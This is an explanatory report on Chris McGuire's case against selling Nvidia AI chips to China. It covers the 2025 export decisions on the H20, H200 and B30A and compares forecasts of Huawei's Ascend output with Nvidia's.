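# Chris McGuire's case against selling Nvidia H20, H200 and Blackwell chips to China

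## Who Chris McGuire is, what the chips are, and the sale decisions of 2025

Chris McGuire is a former government official and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He opposes selling advanced AI chips to China. He argues that computing power is the only ingredient of AI in which the United States clearly leads China, and that selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 would give that lead away.

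In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, a week after President Donald Trump announced the H200 sales, McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. He had been less sweeping a month earlier on the CFR podcast *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, where he said that American universities probably still attract the very best people and that the United States still leads in the highest-quality research. His view on hardware was the same in both.

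McGuire spent about a decade as a State Department civil servant, often on loan to other parts of government. He started in nuclear arms control, working on the New START and INF treaties with Russia. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, he said he moved to technology because he expected the next arms races to happen there. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. His CFR biography, *Chris McGuire*, credits him with crafting and implementing the Biden administration's export controls on semiconductors. He returned to the State Department for the first months of Trump's second term, and CFR announced his fellowship in November 2025. He is therefore defending a policy that is largely his own work, so he knows its details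 unusually well but also has a stake in its reputation.

### The chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. AI developers buy thousands of these chips and connect them. Training, or building an AI model, uses a huge number of chips on one job for a long time. According to McGuire, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018, doubling roughly every six months. Inference, or running a finished model to answer requests, also spreads the work over several chips at once.

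McGuire's main measure is aggregate computing power, the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. "One single H200 chip doesn't actually matter," he told reporters at a briefing the day after the H200 announcement, which CFR published as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025). Within limits, a large enough pool of middling chips can equal a smaller pool of excellent ones (he excludes very old chips like the Pentium II). When he and his colleagues calculated this in government, they assumed that pooling chips loses no performance, which favors whichever side has the weaker chips and needs more of them.

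Two numbers describe what each chip adds to the pool. US export rules measure how much calculation a chip can do by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works at lower precision. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and one that does 200 trillion at 8 bits both have a TPP of 1,600. The second number, memory bandwidth, is how much data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

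Training needs plenty of both TPP and memory bandwidth. McGuire writes that bandwidth often matters more than TPP for inference. Answering a question takes comparatively little calculation, but the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly as it generates the answer.

Three Nvidia chips were at issue in 2025, two from the Hopper generation and one from the next generation, Blackwell. The performance ratios below are McGuire's. The H20's memory type comes from *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

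| Chip | What it is | Processing power (TPP) | Memory | US decision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper chip weakened for China | Less than a sixth of the H200 | HBM3 | Blocked in April, allowed again in the summer |
| H200 | Strongest Hopper chip | Over six times the H20 | HBM3e; about 20 percent more bandwidth than the B30A | Allowed on December 8 |
| B30A | Blackwell chip reduced for China | More than the H200 | About a sixth less bandwidth than the H200 | Refused |

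High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast, stacked memory that AI chips need. The United States separately bans exports to China of the type of HBM used in the H200 when it is not part of a finished chip.

McGuire also says the H200 has nine times the processing power that US export thresholds permit. If it also has just over six times the processing power of the H20, then the H20 would exceed the limit by something like 30 to 50 percent, although Nvidia designed it to comply. The discrepancy probably arises because there is no single limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's 2023 revision based the limits on total processing performance (TPP) together with performance density, meaning processing power relative to the size of the chip, so a less densely packed chip could have a higher TPP and still qualify. The "nine times" figure therefore depends on which threshold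 one picks, and the comparison with the H20, the best American chip that China could buy, is sounder.

### The policy McGuire defends

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned the export to China of AI chips equal to or better than Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had explained the reasoning in a speech a month earlier. He said the United States had traditionally tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals, but that this was no longer enough for technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." In *Protecting the Foundation*, his November 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) quotes the speech as the turning point. His later writing applies Sullivan's phrase about chipmaking to the lead in AI as a whole.

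The two doctrines differ on whether to sell old chips. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can sell a chip once it has one two generations better, but a government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to sell while the buyer lacks an equivalent. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, McGuire argues for withholding older chips because buyers can pool them into data centers able to train the most advanced models, and because China could start building data centers abroad to compete with American ones if it had chips to spare. The policy also includes limits on selling China chipmaking equipment, since a ban on chips would achieve little if China could make its own.

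Nvidia kept designing chips to fit within the export limits, and the US government tightened the limits in response. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the banned models did. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its language models. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules and grants licences, extended the restrictions to both chips. Nvidia then announced the H20, which had much less processing power but kept the fast memory that makes a chip good at inference.

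The Biden administration never put export controls on the H20. McGuire said on the CFR podcast that many officials, himself included, thought it should, "but fundamentally it didn't happen." He also told ChinaTalk that the first controls contained serious errors that took the government a long time to correct. Although the stated aim was "as large of a lead as possible," Nvidia legally sold the H20, a chip well suited to running AI models, to China for more than a year.

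### The H20 reversals

The Trump administration was the first to block the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, and sales stopped. McGuire has endorsed that decision. In the ChinaTalk interview he called memory bandwidth the correct reason for controlling the H20, and conceded that an analysis based on processing power alone leaves out bandwidth.

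The block lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House, and in mid-July the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, immediately objected that the H20's memory made it essential for running trained AI models, regardless of where the chip ranked among Nvidia's products.

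Officials explained the reversal in different ways. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it part of an agreement reached in trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected it to negotiations over Chinese shipments of rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars and electronics. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said selling it would take market share from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, according to Lowe's *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). Two weeks later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, similarly argued in an interview that resuming sales would keep China from speeding up its own chip development, as Pan reported in *White House Adviser Defends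 Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism* (2025).

The trade explanation and the Huawei explanation are separate arguments. Beijing did not need to give anything in return if selling the H20 was good for the United States in itself, but if the sale was a concession, someone should be able to say what the United States got for it. Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative, said at the December briefing that China had not asked for the H20 and that Washington had released it unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with what Bessent and Lutnick said in July. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025) reports that twenty national security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick on July 28 to oppose the sales.

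In August the government approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, on condition that it receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing export licences.

China's internet regulator then raised security concerns about the H20 at the end of July, and in August officials urged Chinese firms to avoid it. By September, the regulator had effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and China's competition authority had announced that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. McGuire saw China's rejection of the chips as a bargaining tactic to get better ones.

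### Blackwell refused, the H200 approved

Huang already hoped to sell China a better chip, a cut-down Blackwell. When a reporter asked Trump about this at a press conference on August 11, he answered, "I think he's coming to see me again about that," according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The question stayed open until Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed China's access to Nvidia processors. Hours later, House members introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to limit exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025).

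No Blackwell sale followed. On the podcast of November 19, McGuire said that Trump had been very clear after Busan that Blackwell chips would go only to American companies. He did not treat this as final, because Bessent had publicly left room for a later change and the administration had already gone "back and forth multiple times." He expected the subject to return around Trump's planned visit to China in April 2026. He also thought that Biden had drawn a line and refused to export anything above it, whereas the Trump administration seemed willing to settle for keeping "some generational gap." He had already complained in the ChinaTalk interview that if companies may sell whatever is slightly better than the best Chinese chip, they gain by exaggerating how good Chinese chips are.

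On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. Other American chip companies would get similar terms, and the Commerce Department was still settling the details. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the government planned to collect its share by routing each chip through US territory for inspection and charging a 25 percent import duty on the way. An import duty may avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had raised doubts about the H20 arrangement.

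Trump said in his post that the sales would support American jobs and that national security would be protected. Doshi doubted that the sales would support American jobs, because TSMC would make the chips in Taiwan whoever bought them. He also noted that the decision came weeks after the Busan meeting, when the main trade terms were already in place, so it could hardly have been a concession made to secure a deal. At the time of Trump's post, prosecutors in Texas were bringing a case against someone accused of illegally exporting H200s to China.

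Defenders of the decision stressed that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, pointed out in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the Hopper design dates from 2022, that Blackwell had since replaced it, and that another generation, Rubin, was due in 2026. On this view, China would get good American chips while the United States kept better ones. This applies the old "couple of generations ahead" standard, which poorly describes the gap between the H200, which Trump approved, and the B30A, which he had refused. The B30A does more calculation than the H200 but moves less data.

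At the briefing the next day, McGuire called the decision "a sea change" but said its effect would depend on how many H200s were sold. A modest number would probably matter little strategically, while a very large number would matter a great deal. He also worried about a reported plan to release each top chip to China after an eighteen-month delay. He said that rule would have Washington discussing Blackwell within a few months and its successors soon after.

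McGuire also disputes the premise behind the sales. He writes that the administration was partly motivated by concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor to Nvidia. If so, the controls would be keeping American chips out of China without limiting China's computing power.

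## Whether Huawei can supply what Nvidia does not

McGuire says Huawei cannot make up for the missing Nvidia chips and falls further behind Nvidia every year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he forecast how much computing power each company would produce through 2027, multiplying the quality of its chips by their number.

### McGuire's forecast

McGuire compared the quality of the chips using the companies' own roadmaps. Jensen Huang presented Nvidia's in March 2025, and Huawei published a three-year roadmap that September. Both give specifications for chips that were not yet on sale. Nvidia's best chip at the time was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C, measured by total processing performance (TPP). McGuire calculated that the gap would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027.

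On Huawei's roadmap, both versions of the Ascend 950, due in 2026, also had a lower TPP than the earlier 910C. Huawei did not plan to release a chip that beat the H200 until the end of 2027, with the Ascend 960. McGuire suspected that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips inside China.

Quantity was harder to estimate, because nobody outside Huawei knew how many chips it made. The Commerce Department had said 200,000 for 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans had said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire ran two scenarios, a median one that started from 400,000 and a high one that doubled the median figures. For Nvidia, he started from Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips in 2025 and assumed 50 percent growth a year.

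| Year | Huawei chips, median | Huawei chips, high | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5 percent |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4 percent |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.125 million | 2 percent |

In the median scenario, Huawei's share starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027. Huawei's chip count grows fivefold in both scenarios, while Nvidia's grows a little more than twofold. Huawei still loses ground because Nvidia's chips keep getting better while Huawei's get weaker.

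Converting both companies' output into H200 equivalents reproduces McGuire's 2026 result. In the high scenario, Huawei makes one million 910Cs and one million 950s. McGuire gives the 910C 80 percent of the H200's TPP, so the 910Cs are equivalent to 800,000 H200s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the 950 at about half of an H100. The H100 differs from the H200 mainly in its memory, so the 950s add about 500,000, for a total of 1.3 million. McGuire also writes that three million H200s would be about 9 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, which implies a total of about 33 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. With the same mix of chips, Huawei would have to make about 51 million of them to match Nvidia.

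### Chipmaking equipment and memory

McGuire's main explanation is equipment. US rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms, so Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometer generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Newer generations fit more transistors into the same area. The best way to reach them is with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their export to China.

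McGuire testified about chipmaking equipment before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on November 20, 2025, eighteen days before Trump approved H200 sales to China. The hearing dealt with loopholes in the rules on that equipment.

McGuire told the subcommittee that China still depends heavily on foreign chipmaking tools. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies have 80 to 85 percent of the world market, and a Chinese plant equipped only with Chinese tools could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometer chips, which first went on sale in 2004. He also described large gaps in the export controls. China can still buy some deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the second most advanced kind of lithography tool, and it bought 90 of them from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Allied companies also maintain equipment in advanced Chinese plants where American engineers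 are barred from working. McGuire wanted Washington to ban sales to China of all tools that can process the 300-millimeter wafers used for advanced chips, restrict foreign servicing, and apply US rules to allied companies until their governments adopt equivalent ones.

McGuire's November testimony is less confident than the article he published in December. In the testimony, he said that without tighter controls China would make more AI chips, enough to train and run advanced models that it otherwise could not. In the article, he wrote that the equipment controls "ensure that this will not change in the foreseeable future." The two statements are compatible if the first is about Huawei's total output and the second is about its output relative to Nvidia's. Someone who read only the article could easily miss this difference.

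Some critics of the chip bans agree with McGuire about restricting chipmaking equipment. ITIF (2025) called allied limits on equipment a far more effective way to slow China than blanket restrictions on chips. At the November hearing, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation said the existing policy was the "worst of both worlds" because American firms lose revenue while China keeps gaining ground, according to Medill on the Hill, a Northwestern University news service. So one can accept McGuire's case on equipment and still want to sell the H200 to China.

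Other analysts doubt that the controls will hold China back for long. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that they will not impede China's capacity to innovate over the longer term. Brookings points to the phone that Huawei released in 2023 with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, four years after the United States cut Huawei off from American technology. But phone processors are much easier to make than AI chips because they are smaller and so less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, only about 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips would work at the same density of defects.

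High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other constraint. The United States restricted exports of it to China in December 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that HBM had become the bottleneck, since SMIC could soon make enough dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for millions of Ascends. Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of the controls and their taking effect. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. After it ran out, SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips in 2026.

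McGuire seems to have misread this estimate. He cites SemiAnalysis as predicting 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 Ascend chips for that year. McGuire called the 800,000 chips in his high scenario double the highest public estimates, although a forecast of about that size had been published three months earlier.

### What Huawei produced in 2025 and 2026

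The SemiAnalysis estimate for 2025 was very close to Huawei's reported shipments. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips that year, according to market researcher IDC's figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). That is four times the Commerce Department's number, which McGuire had been inclined to trust. He told ChinaTalk that if the government published a number, "there's probably good reason for that."

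Patel and colleagues expected about 150,000 of the year's Ascends to be models other than the 910C, mostly the older 910B. A 910C is two 910B processors in one package. If two 910Bs count as one 910C, Huawei made the equivalent of roughly 730,000 910Cs, a little below McGuire's high scenario and far above his median one. His conclusion still holds because he tested it against the high scenario, but his median scenario was much too low.

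Huawei's shipments in 2025 are poor evidence of what China can manufacture, because Huawei could draw on stockpiles of foreign parts. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the export controls, enough for over 1.4 million 910Cs. McGuire concedes that he does not know how many of the chips shipped have TSMC dies and how many have SMIC dies. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Shipments in 2026 are a better test because the stockpiles were running down.

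Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. By March it was also planning to ship some 750,000 of the 950PR, the first version of the Ascend 950, sources told Reuters in TimesLIVE's *ByteDance, Alibaba show keen interest in Huawei’s new AI chip, sources say* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate for all Ascends in 2026 is 1.5 million, exactly halfway between McGuire's two scenarios:

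- 750,000 950PRs
- 430,000 910Cs, using stockpiled and smuggled HBM
- 320,000 of the 950DT, the second version of the 950, which has faster memory. About 240,000 of these use Chinese HBM and the rest smuggled HBM.

Huawei nearly doubled its output in a year when Patel and colleagues had expected it to shrink. It did this largely by avoiding high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses a cheaper and more plentiful kind of memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. As a result, the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei also shrank the dies from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400, probably so that more of them would work. This fits McGuire's suspicion about why the 2026 chip was weaker than its predecessor.

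Tom's Hardware places the performance of Huawei's 950PR between that of the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI estimates it at half an H100. The difference is probably due to numerical precision. The 950PR does about two thousand trillion operations a second at 4 bits, and the H100 does about as many at 8 bits. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies operations per second by bit length, so the 950PR's score is about half the H100's.

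Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range. McGuire forecast 4 percent in his high scenario, but he was partly lucky, because both companies fell about a third short of the output he had assumed, which was 1.3 million H100 equivalents for Huawei and 33 million for Nvidia.

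These figures are estimates, and some share sources. Epoch AI's model of Chinese memory supply relies on SemiAnalysis's numbers, and its separate data on chip sales takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts. Prices are more direct evidence. The Information reported that the price of the 950PR rose by 20 percent within weeks after Chinese tech companies ordered hundreds of thousands of them. Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

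Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia sells so little there now that outselling it doesn't show that Huawei has replaced what Nvidia used to sell. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped to China in 2025, and Huawei's growth in 2026 comes to only 700,000 chips. The shortfall in processing power may be small, at least if most of those Nvidia cards were H20s, which have little of it. But Chinese companies wanted the H20 for its memory, and the 950PR's memory is weak.

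### Huang's reply and the choice of yardstick

In September 2025, Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chips. McGuire called this "patently false" on ChinaTalk, and the roadmaps support him on the chips themselves.

Huang also makes the more serious argument that chip controls are futile because China can use its other advantages to pool chips and scale up its computing power (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Huawei already sells systems built on this principle. Its CloudMatrix links 384 chips, and the newer Atlas 950 SuperPod design links 8,192, whereas a standard Nvidia rack has 72. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst, wrote that "the effective gap is narrowing" through such engineering (The Straits Times).

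McGuire already allows for pooling by assuming that it doesn't reduce performance. He objects that Huawei cannot make many of these systems. He writes that by 2027 it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPods, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. This comparison is unfair to Huawei, because 600 SuperPods hold as many chips as about 68,000 Nvidia racks. His totals for computing power do not have this problem.

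Pooling can slow communication between chips. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at once, while distant chips in a SuperPod share connections that may be congested. Software is a further handicap. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with Huawei's engineers on hand, could not complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia. McGuire uses advertised specifications, which don't account for congestion or software problems. He notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, although its TPP is 80 percent as high. If every Ascend fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's 4 percent would become 3 percent.

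Total processing performance (TPP) alone understates how well Huawei's chips run models, because memory bandwidth often matters more for that work. Epoch AI estimates that the B300, a current Nvidia chip, has nearly seven times the processing power of Huawei's 950DT but only twice the bandwidth. Huawei is still far behind on both measures. If it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's by processing power and 3.2 percent by bandwidth.

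McGuire also counts only Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. He expects including other designers to widen the American lead, because he thinks Huawei has a larger share of Chinese output than Nvidia has of American output. The IDC figures make this doubtful. Huawei accounted for only half of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, with Alibaba's design unit second at about 265,000. If the other Chinese chips were as good as Huawei's, China's total would be about 10 percent of Nvidia's rather than 5. Adding Google's chips to the American side, which McGuire puts at 34 percent of Nvidia's computing power, lowers that to 7.5 percent. With Google still included, the figure would be 5 percent again if the other Chinese chips were only as good as those of Cambricon, a smaller designer whose best chip has about a third of the 910C's power by McGuire's figures. Including the other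 designers would probably narrow the gap slightly, but not enough to change his conclusion.

The choice of Nvidia's worldwide output as the benchmark matters more, because Nvidia supplies most of the world while Huawei mainly supplies China. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, raised this, McGuire called it "a fair question" and allowed that China might be able to support one AI company as a real competitor. The absolute numbers make that plausible. McGuire writes that the largest data center operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would, on paper, fill three data centers of that size. A country with 4 percent of Nvidia's output is very short of computing power overall, but it can still train a large model if it concentrates its chips.

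### The forecast for 2027 and after

McGuire has given different figures for the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips in 2027. He told ChinaTalk that it would be 26-fold, and his House testimony put Huawei's best chip at 4 percent of Nvidia's by the end of 2027, or 25-fold. The December article gives 17-fold. He does not explain the difference, but timing may account for it. In the interview he compared chips that the companies would launch during 2027, whereas the article's graphs show the best chip on sale in the first half of each year, so a chip launched late in 2027 would not appear until 2028. Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is about 17.5-fold, close to the article's.

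Huawei has since moved faster than McGuire assumed. In September 2026 it said it would launch the Ascend 960DT, the training version, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the 960DT is three quarters early, but that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up with demand. McGuire's scenarios for 2027 include only 950s. The 960 should be about twice as powerful as the 950, so replacing all four million chips in his high scenario with 960s would roughly double Huawei's computing power that year.

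His figure for Nvidia also looks too high. He writes that 4.5 million H200s would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's output in 2027, which implies a total of about 150 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of just under 100 million H100s in 2028, a year later. Both corrections raise Huawei's share. Four million 960s would have about the processing power of four million H100s, which is about 4 percent of Epoch AI's 2028 figure and a larger share of Nvidia's 2027 output. But that would still be only about 17 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia in 2026.

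Huawei probably can't get enough memory to make that many 960s in 2027. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and estimates that with Chinese HBM alone Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. China's memory makers are expanding quickly, however. On optimistic assumptions about their growth, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be up to twenty times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

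## What large sales would change, and the case for selling

Nvidia could supply China with more computing power in one year than Huawei is likely to make in several. McGuire thinks sales on that scale would end the United States' lead in AI, because they would remove what he sees as China's only weakness in AI, its hardware.

### Three million H200s

McGuire's main example is a sale of three million H200s in 2026. He considers that number realistic because the chips would provide only about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces that year, and Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the export controls.

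Nvidia rates the H200 at about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Three million H200s would have a combined TPP of about 47 billion. In McGuire's high scenario for 2026, Huawei makes one million 910Cs with a TPP of about 12,600 each and one million 950s with about 8,000 each, for a total of just over 20 billion. Adding the H200s would bring China's new computing power to about 68 billion, 3.3 times as much. This agrees with McGuire's statement in CFR's December article that the sale would "at least triple" what China could add that year.

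The multiple depends on how much China makes for itself:

| Chinese output in 2026 | In H200 equivalents | With three million H200s | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, McGuire's median scenario | 650,000 | 3.65 million | 5.6 |
| Huawei, Epoch AI's estimate | 880,000 | 3.88 million | 4.4 |
| Huawei, McGuire's high scenario | 1.3 million | 4.3 million | 3.3 |
| High scenario, if other Chinese designers together match Huawei | 2.6 million | 5.6 million | 2.2 |

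A month later, McGuire used a much lower figure for Chinese output in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. He wrote that one million H200s would increase the computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent, which implies that China would otherwise install the equivalent of only 400,000, less than a third of his high scenario. On Epoch AI's estimate, a million H200s would add about 114 percent.

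These multiples apply to the chips China adds in a year, and China already has many others. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, the United States had 74 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025 and China had 14 percent. That ratio of about five to one is far smaller than the gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's, probably because Chinese companies had been buying and smuggling Nvidia chips for years.

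The United States would still be ahead after the sale. By McGuire's figures, Nvidia would have the equivalent of about 30 million H200s left for other customers in 2026, seven times China's total. Even if American companies got only half of those, they would add about 3.5 times as much computing power as China.

*Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than two million chips in a year if the US government set no limit. The American advantage in installed computing power would then fall from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. Phillips-Robins argues that a couple of hundred thousand chips would do much less, because many would replace ones that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely. Sales well below three million could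 still have a large effect, as IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that about 890,000 chips would seriously boost China's most advanced AI.

McGuire also writes that without the sale, China could not make as much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029. It may take longer. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, if limited to Chinese memory, would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028. China would get about four times that in 2026 if it bought the three million H200s.

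### What China could do with the chips

McGuire expects Chinese companies to use the chips mainly to train models. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split three million H200s equally and each put its 750,000 in one data center, each data center would be almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus. He acknowledges that American companies were already building larger ones, but he thinks DeepSeek and others could build models much closer to the best American ones, and perhaps match them.

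Leading Chinese AI scientists agree that they are short of chips. Matt Pottinger quoted several of them in January 2026, in House testimony that FDD (2026) published. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave China at most a 20 percent chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, because of its shortage of computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap with the United States might be widening. These scientists have a reason to complain, since they also need Beijing's permission to import chips, but DeepSeek reports the same shortage in its technical papers.

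McGuire also expects Chinese cloud companies to start competing abroad. In December 2025 he knew of no large AI data center outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese rivals, a gap he attributes mainly to China's lack of chips. With more chips, he thinks, China could offer developing countries cheap, subsidized data centers, much as it already finances infrastructure around the world.

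McGuire points out that China could use H200s at home and send Ascends to those data centers abroad. But he says Chinese demand for computing power is growing faster than supply. If he is right, Chinese companies will probably want to keep both kinds of chip at home for some time.

On ChinaTalk, McGuire described three military uses of AI. Software that plans logistics could erode the US military's unusually large advantage in getting fuel and munitions where they are needed. AI could also help China break into an enemy's computer networks, and it could let drones work together without human direction. Thousands of drones in contact with their base would constantly send requests to data centers, which would need a lot of chips to answer them. He doubts that selling only to civilian buyers would help, because China could use American chips for business and keep its own for the military.

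Jensen Huang has repeatedly said that China's military is not interested in Nvidia's products. Bresnick (2026) disagrees in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, citing a Georgetown University study of thousands of the military's public purchasing documents. The documents include requests for AI systems and for American-designed chips to run them. DeepSeek's models, which the company trains on Nvidia hardware, also appear repeatedly.

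However, many of the requests are for small sums, and Bresnick notes that some military uses, such as recognizing targets in images, do not necessarily require advanced chips. The documents are good evidence that China's military wants American chips, but it is far less certain how much the military would gain from three million more in civilian data centers. Those chips might help it mostly by improving Chinese models, which it could then adopt.

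Large sales could also weaken the limits on chipmaking equipment that keep Huawei's output down. At the CFR briefing, McGuire said allied governments used to ask why they should stop selling China tools if American companies would sell it the chips. They agreed to restrict equipment after Washington restricted its own chip companies in October 2022. If the Dutch now changed their minds, Washington could still block ASML's machines because they contain American technology, but McGuire conceded this would be unpopular and perhaps inconsistent.

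He also offered one defense of the sale, which is that selling China the chips would do little harm if AI turns out to matter much less than people expect. But the Trump administration treats AI as strategically important, so it can hardly use this defense.

### Whether algorithms matter more than chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips limit AI less than they used to. Developers can improve models with better algorithms and more efficient ways of running them, and a country also benefits from using AI widely, which often requires only smaller models. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model at much lower cost than its American competitors. But DeepSeek trained that model on Nvidia chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit China's computing power.

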